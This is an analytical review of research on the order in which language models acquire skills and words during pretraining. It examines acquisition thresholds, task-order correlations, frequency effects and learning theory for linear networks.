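The studies of copying, grammar and facts used different tests and mostly different models, so their dates don't form a single timetable. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu and colleagues ran the same 91 tasks on checkpoints from four families of open models to test their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that models acquire skills in a stable order, that different models share this order, and that composite tasks come after the simpler tasks they combine. The models' orders agreed closely under one definition of "acquired" but much less under another.

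### From copying to multi-step reasoning

Of the 91 tasks, 53 are simple. A model may have to copy the string "gTpigTHK", turn "run" into "running", name the capital of Afghanistan, or say who "she" is in "Alice told Bob that she would be late". Some of the harder tasks, such as memorising 30 pairs of words and numbers, come from a 1976 set of ability tests for people. The other 38 are composite tasks, which chain simple operations. For example, to turn "run" into "RUNNING", a model must form the gerund and put it in capitals. An answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly.

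The paper's text describes nine models: Pythia with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters; OLMo 2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion; and Olmo 3, Amber and CrystalCoder with 7 billion each. The main results table also includes Pythia-2.8B, which makes ten models and 45 pairs. Liu and colleagues used about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training, or from the full 300 billion for Pythia. They say the checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart, but 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart.

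Models first learned to copy, answer simple pronoun questions, and pick facts out of a short passage. They next learned to change letters to upper or lower case, then to form plurals and gerunds. Translation and other tasks that need outside knowledge came later. Multi-step arithmetic and the more complex reasoning tasks came last, and some models never acquired them.

In the main comparison, a model counts as having acquired a task at the first checkpoint where its accuracy exceeds 80%. The rank correlation between the orders in which two models acquired tasks averaged 0.81. It ranged from 0.64, between Pythia-410M and OLMo-2-13B, to 0.93 among the larger OLMo models. Amber trained mostly on ordinary language and CrystalCoder on a mixture with much more code, yet their orders had a correlation of 0.87.

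All 45 correlations are statistically significant, but this only shows that the orders are related, which we would expect anyway for tasks that range from copying a string to three-step arithmetic. A more useful baseline would be the correlation between two runs of the same model with different seeds. Liu and colleagues had only one run of each model, so we don't know how close 0.81 is to the highest agreement we could expect.

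### Composite tasks and their components

Liu and colleagues report 76 comparisons between composite tasks and their components. In 54 of these (71%), the composite came no earlier than either component. In 19 it came before one component (a "weak inversion"), and in 3 it came before both (a "strong inversion"). If a composite and its two components arrived in random order without ties, the composite would come last a third of the time. It is unclear what the 76 comparisons are, since there are twice as many of them as composite tasks, but far fewer than composite-model pairs.

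Ties also count in favour of the hypothesis. If a composite and its component first pass 80% at the same checkpoint, the composite counts as "no earlier", even if the model acquired it several billion tokens before the component. Accuracy on composites that reverse a word, such as "run" to "gninnur", usually stayed at zero throughout training, and a composite that the model never acquires can't violate the predicted order.

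A composite may also come later because it gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model forms gerunds correctly 85% of the time and capitalises correctly 85% of the time, and the errors are independent. It has acquired both components by the 80% rule, but its accuracy on the composite is only 0.85², or 72%. The composite will pass 80% when both components reach about 89%. Showing that the components are prerequisites would take an experiment that intervenes on training, because this delay can occur even if they aren't.

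All three strong inversions involve the task of giving the first letter of a word or sentence. The paper's examples suggest that this may be because the simple and composite tasks use different inputs. The simple task is to give the first letter of "the cat went up the tree", while one composite task is to give the first letter of "AFGHANISTAN" in lower case. Finding the first letter may be easier for a single word than for a sentence, which would make the simple task harder than the matching step in the composite.

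### Predicting a learning curve from internal states

Liu and colleagues also tested whether tasks that a model represents similarly have similar learning curves. They used function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. When a prompt contains several examples of a task, such as "run → running", a model forms an internal summary of the task. A function vector is an estimate of this summary, averaged over many prompts. Adding it to the model's internal state can make the model perform the task without examples.

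The usual method averages the outputs of a few attention heads that have a large effect on the task. Liu and colleagues used this method for OLMo-2-13B, but for the other eight models they averaged the whole internal state at one layer:

v = (1/N) Σ h(xᵢ),

where h(xᵢ) is the state at the last position of prompt i, just before the model's answer, and N is the number of prompts that the model answered correctly.

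They then held out one composite task at a time and predicted its accuracy at each checkpoint by combining the curves of the other tasks. The similarity between tasks i and j was

K(vᵢ, vⱼ) = exp(−|vᵢ − vⱼ|² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines how quickly it falls. The method, kernel ridge regression, learns how to weight the curves using these similarities. Liu and colleagues applied it to 26 composites, after discarding tasks with almost no change in accuracy, mostly those that involve reversal. The average R² for each model was between about 0.68 and 0.84, and the average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points.

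The R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it ignores errors in height. If accuracy rises through 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, a prediction of half those values at every checkpoint has an R² of 1, even though its average error is 25 points. Most learning curves rise and then level off, so the average curve of all the other tasks might predict a held-out curve fairly well, and it would be a good baseline for judging how much the function vectors contribute.

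When Liu and colleagues made predictions from simple tasks alone, the average error grew by 13.5 points. They conclude that composite tasks share an obstacle that isn't visible in their components. However, the average R² across models fell only from 0.75 to 0.69, and it rose in two models, so the simple tasks predicted the shape of the curves almost as well but got the height wrong. Because the vectors come from correct answers, the method works only if a model can already do the task at least some of the time, so it can't forecast a skill that no checkpoint has.

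### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold is the same score for every model, while a relative threshold is a fraction of each model's own best score on the task. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues compare two versions of each on nine models, or 36 pairs.

| Criterion | Mean ρ | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
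| 50% of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

An example with invented scores shows how the order of two tasks can reverse:

| Tokens | 20B | 40B | 60B | 80B | 100B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Task B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

With an absolute threshold of 0.5, the model acquires B at 60 billion tokens and never acquires A. With a relative threshold of half of each task's best score, which is 0.20 for A and 0.475 for B, the model acquires A by 20 billion tokens and B at 60 billion. Changing the absolute threshold can also change the order. At 0.35, the model acquires A at 40 billion tokens and B at 60 billion.

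An absolute threshold marks when a model becomes good at a task, while a relative threshold marks when most of its improvement happens. A relative threshold also depends on when training stops. If the run in the example ended at 40 billion tokens, B's best score would be 0.30, and the model would reach half of it at 40 billion tokens instead of 60 billion, even though training up to that point was the same.

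Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds agree less because they depend on each model's best score. They argue that a weak model may reach its threshold early while still doing the task poorly, and that a stronger model may never reach the same criterion. The second claim can't be right, because any model with a score above zero reaches 80% of its own best score at some checkpoint.

The first part can be tested with the correlations they list for each pair of models. If weak models caused the drop, strong models should still agree with each other under a relative threshold. The table below averages the correlations for three groups of pairs. It leaves out OLMo-2-1B, which is much smaller than the other OLMo and LLM360 models. The Pythia models trained on less than a third as much text as the others, and two of the three are small.

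| Pairs | Number | 50% accuracy | 50% of best score | 80% at three checkpoints | 80% of best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Pythia models | 3 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Two OLMo or LLM360 models (7B to 13B) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| One from each group | 15 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.37 |

The mixed pairs agree least under relative thresholds, as one would expect if differences in best score matter. But weak models can't be the whole explanation. At the 50% level, the average correlation between the larger OLMo and LLM360 models falls from 0.90 to 0.57, while the correlation between Pythia models barely falls. (The Pythia models' shared data order may help them agree.)

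Some of the agreement under absolute thresholds may instead reflect how hard the tasks are. Suppose accuracy on every task follows the same curve during training, scaled to a different final score. All the tasks then reach half their best score together, but those with the highest final scores pass an absolute threshold first. Two models whose final scores rank the tasks the same way would have the same "order of acquisition", even though neither learned any task before another. Comparing the absolute order with the order of final scores would show how much of the 0.81 comes from this.

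Relative thresholds have a different weakness, which is that they can be very low. If a model's best score on a 20-item task is 10%, one correct answer reaches half that score. If its best score on a five-option quiz is 40%, it can reach half of that by guessing. A relative threshold should therefore apply to improvement above chance, and only to tasks on which the model improves meaningfully.

### Tasks that a model never acquires

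Under an absolute threshold, some tasks have no acquisition time because the model never reaches the threshold on them. Liu and colleagues assign all of these tasks the same time, just after the end of training, so they tie for last place. Two models that fail the same tasks will therefore appear to have similar acquisition orders, even if they acquire the other tasks in unrelated orders.

Suppose there are n tasks, neither model acquires k of them, and their orders for the remaining m tasks have a correlation of zero. If tied tasks share their average rank, the overall correlation is

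ρ = 3kn / (3kn + m² − 1).

With ten tasks, five of which neither model acquires, this is 150/174, or 0.86. With 91 tasks, where neither model acquires the 12 composites that end in a reversed word, it is 0.34. That is far below 0.81, so these ties alone can't explain the result, but they do raise it. Shared failures are evidence that the same tasks are hard for different models, but not that the models learn the other tasks in the same order.

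*Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) provides a partial check. Cheng and colleagues trained four models with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of web text. One started from random weights, and the other three first trained on about 2.6 billion tokens of logical derivations, simple algorithms or nested brackets. They kept the 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks on which at least one of their models reached 80% accuracy.

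The correlations between orders use only 10 to 15 tasks per pair, apparently those that both models acquired. They range from 0.56 to 0.90, and those that involve the randomly initialised model are all between 0.77 and 0.80. The orders can therefore agree quite well even without counting tasks that neither model acquired. But the four models, each trained once, shared an architecture and a kind of training text, so their orders should agree more than those of models from different families. The small number of tasks also makes each correlation imprecise.

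### Exact answers and probabilities

Exact-match scoring favours short answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets an L-token answer exactly right with probability pᴸ. To reach 50% on a five-token answer, p must be 0.5^(1/5), or about 87%.

| Probability per token | One-token answer | Five-token answer | Average wrong tokens out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
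| 0.50 | 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.87 | 87% | 50% | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

Counting an answer as correct only if every token is correct can reverse the order in which a model acquires two tasks. A model that predicts each token correctly with probability 0.60 on one-token answers and 0.85 on five-token answers scores 60% on the first task and 44% (0.85⁵) on the second. At a threshold of 50%, it has acquired only the first task, although it predicts each token of the second more reliably.

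Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this argument to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models. They tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy on longer answers jumped as the models got larger, but when the researchers scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the sudden improvements others had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, came from two scoring rules: exact match, and a rule that gave credit only when the correct option in a multiple-choice question had the highest probability.

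Those comparisons are between finished models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints. The independence assumption is only approximate. Once a model has produced the first part of "Afghanistan", for instance, the rest is almost certain, so a long answer may be nearly as easy as a short one. Answer length doesn't determine the order Liu and colleagues found, since copying a random string takes several tokens and is still acquired first.

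Changing the metric doesn't always remove the jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had already reported that three BIG-Bench tasks still improved abruptly with model size under metrics that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Scores began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, whether the researchers measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, or the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities).

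*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced exact match with the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes smoothly as the model's probabilities change. Models trained to do addition still split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. By contrast, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of thousands of models on public leaderboards in which none of twelve benchmarks had a sharp transition. Scoring rules seem to produce some jumps but not all.

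For the order of learning, using comparable scores across tasks matters more than whether a curve is sharp. A per-token probability score doesn't penalize long answers, but a model that gives each correct token 80% probability may still be unable to do the task. Measuring both per-token probability and task success would separate tasks that a model learns late from tasks that only appear late because their answers are long.

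### Internal information and visible behaviour

Researchers can also look for a skill inside a model by training a classifier, called a probe, on its internal states. Probes tend to detect a skill earlier in training than tests of the model's answers do, as He and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement in Pythia.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports a similar gap in OLMo-2-7B on questions about people mentioned in a text. At 5 billion training tokens, the model's internal states seemed to represent a question by the person it named. Later they represented it by that person's place in the order of mention, but the model could not yet use this information to find the answer.

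The early checkpoints in that study also answered in full sentences, so the researchers gave credit for any answer that named the right content. An exact-match test would have failed a correct answer with extra words around it, and the acquisition time would then partly reflect when the model learned the expected format. A probe can date a skill too early, because it can extract information that the model never uses. An order that mixes the two methods would therefore tend to put the probed skills too early.

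### First success or lasting success

Scores fluctuate between checkpoints, so the first time a model passes a threshold may be luck, particularly on short tests. Liu and colleagues' tests have between 5 and 1,000 items. Three of their logic tests have 12 items each, which seem to have only two possible answers. A model that guesses has a 1.9% chance of getting at least 10 of the 12 right and passing 80%. If it guessed independently at each of 20 checkpoints, it would have about a one in three chance of passing at least once. (An absolute threshold of 50% is even less suitable for these tests, because guessing gives an average score of 50%.)

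Requiring three successes in a row makes this kind of luck very unlikely, but it made little difference to the average result. For the nine models in both comparisons, the mean correlation at the 80% level was 0.82 for the first success and 0.79 for three in a row, and no pair's correlation fell by more than about 0.1. The choice between these definitions may matter more for skills that models gain and lose again, such as the grammatical contrasts with U-shaped curves. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* treats timing, forgetting and stability as separate aspects of how models learn individual tokens. Another option is to fit an S-shaped curve to the scores and use its midpoint as the time of acquisition, although this works poorly when the scores go up and down.

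### Steps, tokens or loss

Researchers can measure acquisition time in steps, tokens or training loss. Within one run, the choice usually doesn't affect the order of tasks. Tokens increase with every step, and if the loss falls steadily, a task acquired at an earlier step is also acquired at a higher loss. Rank correlations between models are then the same for all three measures. A loss spike breaks this equivalence because the model passes through the same loss more than once.

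How quickly models appear to learn a task relative to one another depends on how researchers measure training progress. When models are compared at the same loss, as Choshen and colleagues did by matching perplexity, much of the difference in speed between small and large models disappears. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) followed OPT models with up to 175 billion parameters and found that models with similar perplexity made similar predictions, whatever their size. It concludes that models of different sizes learn the same phenomena in the same order.

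But losses are comparable only if the models predict the same text in the same units. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.80 nats per token and its tokens average 4.0 bytes, while another has a loss of 3.00 nats per token and its tokens average 4.5 bytes. The second model has the higher loss per token but the lower loss per byte, at 0.67 nats compared with 0.70. Measuring loss per byte on the same text fixes this, but differences in training data can still make the comparison misleading. A model trained mostly on code could have a high loss on ordinary English and still be good at changing the case of letters.

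### Widely spaced checkpoints

The 91 tasks can have only about 21 different acquisition times, because there are about 20 checkpoints and all the tasks that a model never acquires share last place. On average, more than four tasks share each time. In the two-task example, the tasks tie at 60 billion tokens when the threshold is 0.40. If B's accuracy rose in a straight line between checkpoints, it would have reached 0.40 at 48 billion tokens.

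Ties can increase the agreement between models by hiding small disagreements. In the earlier five-task example, the correlation was 0.8 because the models differed in the order of the first two tasks and of the last two. If the two tasks in each pair were acquired between the same two checkpoints, both models would have the same ties and the correlation would be 1. Ties could also hide an order that the models share.

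Wide spacing also limits how early the sequence can start. With evenly spaced checkpoints, the first would come at about 15 billion tokens in Pythia and 50 billion in the other models. Pythia's predictions stop resembling word-pair statistics long before 15 billion tokens, and induction heads have probably formed by then too. Liu and colleagues' order therefore starts after most of the early stages, and it can't show the order of tasks that a model has already acquired by the first checkpoint. More checkpoints early in training, as in the Pythia suite, would help with both problems.

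### Making orders comparable

A study is most useful to others when it publishes every model's score on every task at every checkpoint, because they can then apply their own criteria. Liu and colleagues have released their data and code, and readers can already use their pair-by-pair tables to test part of their explanation for the low agreement under relative thresholds. A study that reports acquisition times should state the exact rule it used, including the threshold, whether the model must stay above it, and how the rule treats chance performance. It should also publish the number of test items, the length of the answers and the prompt format with the scores.

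A study that compares models should report how many tasks neither model acquired and give a separate correlation for the tasks that both acquired. It should also report the number of ties, the spacing of checkpoints in tokens, and the loss per byte on a shared text. The correlation between final scores would show whether the models agree on more than difficulty, and the correlation between two seeds of the same model would show how much agreement to expect. If an order holds under both an absolute threshold and a relative one that corrects for chance, it is much less likely to result from the definition of "acquired".

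## How much of the order data frequency explains

Studies of words give the clearest estimates of how much data frequency matters, because words are easier to count in training data than skills such as translation. Frequency accounts for over 90% of the variation in when small models acquire different words, and about three quarters for single tokens in context. Nobody has a comparable estimate for larger skills.

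### Word learning in models and children

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) compared models and children on 611 words from a checklist of children's early vocabulary. They trained GPT-2, BERT, and two LSTMs (an older recurrent design) on books and Wikipedia. The four models had 37 to 109 million parameters, and one of the LSTMs used the text on both sides of a word.

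At about 200 points in training, they measured each word's average surprisal over up to 512 occurrences and fitted an S-shaped curve to the averages. Surprisal is −log₂ P(word), the loss in bits. A word's acquisition time was the step at which the curve had fallen halfway from the surprisal of a random guess to the lowest surprisal the model reached for that word. For children, it was the age at which half of them said the word, according to their parents.

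Chang and Bergen then used linear regression to predict the logarithm of acquisition time from five properties: the word's log frequency, the average length of the sentences containing it, its number of letters, its concreteness as rated by people, and its class, such as noun or verb. R² is the share of the variance that a regression explains.

| | Models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| R² for frequency alone | 0.91 to 0.94 | 0.01 |
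| R² for all five properties | 0.92 to 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Words in longer sentences | later, except in the one-directional LSTM | later |
| Words with more letters | earlier | later |
| Concrete words | no significant effect | earlier |
| Nouns, compared with verbs and adjectives | later in GPT-2 and the one-directional LSTM | earlier |

The models' first words included "the" and "and", and their last included "giraffe" and "popsicle". Children started with words like "mommy", "ball" and "woof". Frequency alone explains almost nothing for children, partly because they learn very common words such as "if" late. Once the regression included the other properties, children did tend to learn more frequent words earlier. Saying a word is also a different ability from predicting it, so the contrast between 0.01 and 0.94 isn't purely a difference in how children and models learn.

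The criterion for models also favours frequent words. The one-directional LSTM's surprisal on the word "for" started at 14.9 bits and fell to 4.4, which puts the halfway point at 9.65 bits. A model that predicts from word frequencies alone already does better than this on any word that makes up more than about 0.12% of the text, as "for" easily does. On a word that occurs once in a million tokens, its surprisal is 19.9 bits, which is worse than a random guess, so a model can acquire that word only by using context.

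Chang and Bergen observed a rise in surprisal for "lollipop". They were among the first to report that models' predictions shift from matching single-word frequencies to matching word-pair statistics. They measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each model's predictions and these statistics, and found the shift in all four models. The divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical. GPT-2 and BERT start with random position information, so nothing in their design favours neighbouring words. Some of frequency's R² comes from the early single-word stage, when a model can acquire common words without using context.

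### Single tokens in context

Averaging over hundreds of sentences hides the effect of context. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) instead followed a million individual tokens, each in its own passage. They trained five 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models, each with a different seed and data order, and saved 222 checkpoints per run. They fitted a flexible curve to each token's surprisal and again used the halfway point as the acquisition time.

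They also measured forgetting by adding up all the rises in a token's fitted curve, and stability by comparing the token's curves across the five runs. The table shows how much each predictor adds to the percentage of variance that the regression explains.

| Predictor | Acquisition time | Forgetting | Final surprisal | Differences between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token frequency | 76.3 | 8.3 | 26.8 | 19.5 |
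| Probability given the previous four tokens | 0.1 | 14.9 | 32.5 | 4.2 |
| Length of the context | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Frequency of the words in the context | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Variety of contexts in which the token occurs | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Part of speech | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| All six | 78.1 | 27.2 | 61.2 | 28.1 |

In such a table, the first predictor usually gets credit for anything it shares with the later ones. Frequency and the four-token estimate had a correlation of 0.63, and the researchers assigned the overlap to frequency. The part of the four-token estimate that is independent of frequency adds almost nothing to the prediction of acquisition time. It adds more than frequency does to the prediction of forgetting, so what makes a model learn a token early is not the same as what makes it retain the token. (A rise in surprisal doesn't always mean that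 the model has got worse, because it may have moved probability to other reasonable continuations.)

The remaining variation in acquisition time is mostly not noise. The times from any two runs had an average correlation of 0.84. If the differences between runs are independent, the average of five runs has a reliability of

5 × 0.84 / (1 + 4 × 0.84) = 0.96,

so about 96% of its variance would be reproducible. The six predictors explain 78%, which leaves about 18% that is consistent across seeds but that none of them captures, at least in a linear regression. Token frequency can't explain any difference between two occurrences of the same token, because the count is the same for both.

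The 76% also depends on the range of frequencies in the sample, which runs from words like "the" to very rare tokens. If the standard deviation of log frequency were a quarter as large, and the relationship with acquisition time stayed the same, frequency would explain about 17%. Frequency could therefore explain most of the order in which models learn words but little of the order in which they learn skills that are about equally common.

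Some early acquisition times are misleading because the halfway point is a relative threshold. Of the 122 tokens that were among both the earliest 1% in acquisition time and the least predictable 1% by the four-token estimate, 96% had predictions that never improved on a random guess by more than 5%. These predictions passed the halfway point early because their total improvement was so small.

### Learning times in larger runs

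Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, applied a similar method to much larger models. They modelled the loss on each token as a single drop,

ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ[1 − σ(λ(t − τ))],

where ℓ_after is the final loss, Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its sharpness, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The learning time τ is the point at which half the drop has happened. If the loss on a token falls from 6 nats to 2 and τ is 40,000 steps, the loss is 4 nats at step 40,000.

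The study includes more than 110 runs. The longest trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, while models of up to 6 billion parameters trained on only 10 billion. Another 50 runs trained a 290-million-parameter model on 1 to 35 billion tokens.

Wang and colleagues call the distribution of τ across tokens the learning-time spectrum. Models learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, roughly following a power law. When the researchers lined up the drops by learning time, tokens from different kinds of text had almost the same average drop. They approximately reproduced how fast the total loss fell by placing one average drop at each token's learning time. This is evidence from ordinary text that a smooth total loss curve can consist of many separate transitions. However, fitting a curve with a single drop gives one learning time even for a token that improves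 in several stages.

On average, the model learned tokens earlier if they were more frequent and later if they had a longer dependency length. Wang and colleagues define dependency length as the shortest context that gives 90% of the model's full-context performance on a token. The model learned general web text, books and papers first, then mathematics and factual text, and then reasoning, question answering and code.

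Wang and colleagues report only group averages, so these comparisons don't show how much of the variation each factor explains. Suppose three equally large groups of tokens have average learning times of 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 steps. If the standard deviation within each group is 5,000 steps, group membership explains 73% of the variance. If it is 20,000 steps, group membership explains only 14%, although a plot of the averages would look the same.

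The comparisons also consider one factor at a time, although tokens that need a long context might be rarer, and code might contain more rare tokens and more tokens that need a long context. Dependency length is computed from a model's own predictions, so it isn't a measure of a priori complexity either. It does measure how much context the model needed, which the regression on single tokens left out. The context length in that regression was the amount of text before a token.

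### Changing the frequency

A regression on natural text can't separate frequency from every property that tends to accompany it. In Chang and Bergen's data, more frequent words were also shorter and less concrete. The researchers had measured length and concreteness, so they could include them in the regression, but they had no measure of how complicated a word's use is.

A regression might find that models learn a pattern eight times as fast if it is ten times as common. If common patterns are also simpler, some of that advantage comes from simplicity. Making one pattern ten times as common, without changing the pattern, might make the model learn it only twice as fast. This intervention measures the effect of frequency directly, provided nothing else changes.

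*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* describes two such interventions. The researchers trained 163-million-parameter models from scratch on natural text mixed with sentences that compare two countries by area. The data totaled 1.1 billion tokens, and they ran each experiment with three seeds.

At each checkpoint, they asked the model to compare pairs of countries and used a logistic regression to predict its choices. The regression had three inputs: which country the training text had mentioned more often so far, which came first in the question, and which was larger. They measured each input's importance by how much the regression's accuracy fell when they removed it.

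| Share of task data | Choosing the more frequent country | Choosing by position | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | continues to the end | does not appear |
| 0.1% | same | for a short period | from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | same | does not appear | within the first 1,000 steps |

More task data led to earlier acquisition, and the effect must be causal because the researchers set the amounts themselves. They conclude that below a critical density of task data, the model never learns to compare. Slow learning could be a simpler explanation. If acquisition time is inversely proportional to frequency, as in one version of Michaud and colleagues' model, a language model that needs 2,500 steps with 0.1% task data would need 25,000 steps with 0.01%. A shorter run couldn't show whether the model would eventually learn.

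The second experiment kept the task data at 0.1% and changed how often individual countries appeared. Natural text mentions a few countries very often and most countries rarely. When countries were mentioned about equally often in both the natural text and the task sentences, the early preference for frequent countries nearly disappeared, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. The amount of task data therefore does not alone determine when a model learns the task. However, equalizing the mentions in natural text required selecting different documents, which may also have changed the topics.

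This seems to conflict with the result for invented biographies, where a moderately uneven distribution of people shortened the plateau. Seeing a few people often seems to have helped the model form its recall circuit there. In comparisons, an uneven distribution also lets the model use frequency as a shortcut, because larger countries tend to appear more often. The effect of the distribution may depend on whether frequency helps to predict the answer.

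OLMo-2 models trained on natural text went through similar stages. At the first public checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor of the 32-billion-parameter model's choices on 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong, so the model was probably not yet comparing the values.

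### Simple patterns or frequent ones

Biderman and colleagues point out that models may learn simple patterns first only because the data contain more of them. They suggest, but have not tested, that this confound could extend beyond research on low-order statistics and also explain "spectral bias", the finding that networks learn functions that vary slowly before functions that oscillate rapidly.

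Wang and colleagues explain the learning-time spectrum by assuming that language has levels of patterns, with the number of patterns at level k growing as aᵏ and the frequency of each one shrinking as q⁻ᵏ, where a and q are both greater than 1. They also assume that learning time increases with level or rarity. From these assumptions they derive a power law, but every complex pattern in their model is also rare, so we can't tell from the shape of the spectrum whether complexity or rarity delays learning.

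The case for frequency alone is fairly strong. There is a clear mechanism, since frequent patterns contribute to more updates. Frequency explains most of the variation in when models acquire words, and the other measured properties add very little. Increasing a pattern's frequency also speeds up learning in controlled experiments, including those on invented people and country comparisons. Complexity could then appear to matter only because a longer sequence is never more common than the shorter ones it contains.

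Models can learn equally common patterns at very different times. Wang and colleagues trained a small Transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, using addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 23. Each length made up a tenth of the data, and the loss depended only on the final answer. The model still learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last.

The experiment equalised the frequency of each length, but not of each expression. If the shortest expressions combine two numbers with one operation, there are 23 × 23 × 3 = 1,587 of them. Each would appear about 3,200 times in the 51.2 million training examples, while most long expressions would appear once at most. Long expressions also contain the same operations as short ones, so the model gets more practice at single operations than at long chains. One could therefore argue that frequency still explains the order.

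This defence is hard to test because the frequency of a pattern depends on what counts as an occurrence. "The keys to the cabinet are" could count as an occurrence of the pair "cabinet are", of a plural verb, or of agreement across an intervening noun. If researchers can choose the category after seeing when the model learned it, frequency can explain any order. A fair test requires them to choose the categories before training, just as a test of simplicity requires them to choose a measure beforehand.

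In a second run, Wang and colleagues made the frequency of each expression length L proportional to 1/L², so the shortest expressions made up about 65% of the data and the longest about 0.6%. The order in which the model learned individual test expressions correlated at 0.87 with the order in the first run. But the uneven mixture also favoured the shortest expressions, so this is weaker evidence against an effect of frequency than it seems. If the longest expressions were the most common, frequency and complexity would favour different orders.

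How much additional examples helped also depended on the stage of training. Wang and colleagues divided the arithmetic examples into 100 groups by when the model had learned them in the first run. They then resumed training from three checkpoints for 10,000 steps, each time giving one group an extra 10 percentage points of the data. Groups 25 to 30 gave the largest improvement from the checkpoint a quarter of the way through the original run, groups 50 to 60 from the halfway checkpoint, and groups 70 to 90 from the three-quarter checkpoint. The best choices sped up learning by factors of 2.3, 3.4 and 5.6, respectively. Groups that the model had originally learned much later than the checkpoint gave little or no benefit.

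Frequency therefore has a causal effect, but the effect seems to depend on what the model has already learned. In related work on natural text, Chang, Tu and Bergen found that sudden rises and drops in a token's surprisal came at similar points in all five training runs, although each run used a different data order and the overall mixture never changed. They argue that the models must have reached a state that made these changes possible, and that some learning depends on earlier learning.

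Model size matters too. OLMo-2's 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never learned to compare countries by area. The 13-billion-parameter model learned after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. The smaller models trained on about 4 trillion tokens from essentially the same collection of text, so the frequency of relevant examples can't explain why they failed.

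## Theory: the strongest patterns in the data are learned first

Learning a pattern helps a model more if the pattern is common and if it improves each prediction a lot. A theory of very simple networks combines these two factors into one number, the strength of the pattern in the data, and uses it to derive when a network will learn the pattern. The theory can also explain why learning often happens in stages. However, its proofs only cover networks much simpler than a language model.

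### The two-layer linear network

A linear network only multiplies its input x by a series of weight matrices. With two layers, its prediction is ŷ = W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the two-layer network learns it differently. Saxe and colleagues solved this case in 2014, and Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) review the solution in *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First*.

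The relevant property of the data is the input-output covariance, a matrix that records how each output varies with each input. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern of inputs with a pattern of outputs, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two vary together. If the inputs identify animals and the outputs list their properties, a strong mode might separate birds from fish and a weaker one robins from canaries.

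The derivation assumes that the loss is the squared error, that the inputs are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1, and that the training steps are extremely small. It also assumes that the initial weights are small, equally strong in both layers, and already aligned with the modes. Each mode then develops independently of the others. Let u be its strength in the first layer and w its strength in the second, so that it contributes a = uw to the prediction. The remaining error is s − a, and gradient descent gives

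τ du/dt = w(s − a) and τ dw/dt = u(s − a),

where τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. By the product rule, τ da/dt = (u² + w²)(s − a). Because u and w are equal, u² and w² both equal a, so

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

If the mode starts at strength a₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve,

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)),

which reaches half its final strength at time (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). Starting from 0.001, a mode with s = 4 takes 1.04τ, and a mode with s = 1 takes 3.45τ. The table follows a network with these two modes, whose loss is half the sum of the squared errors.

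| Time in units of τ | Strong mode (s = 4) | Weak mode (s = 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
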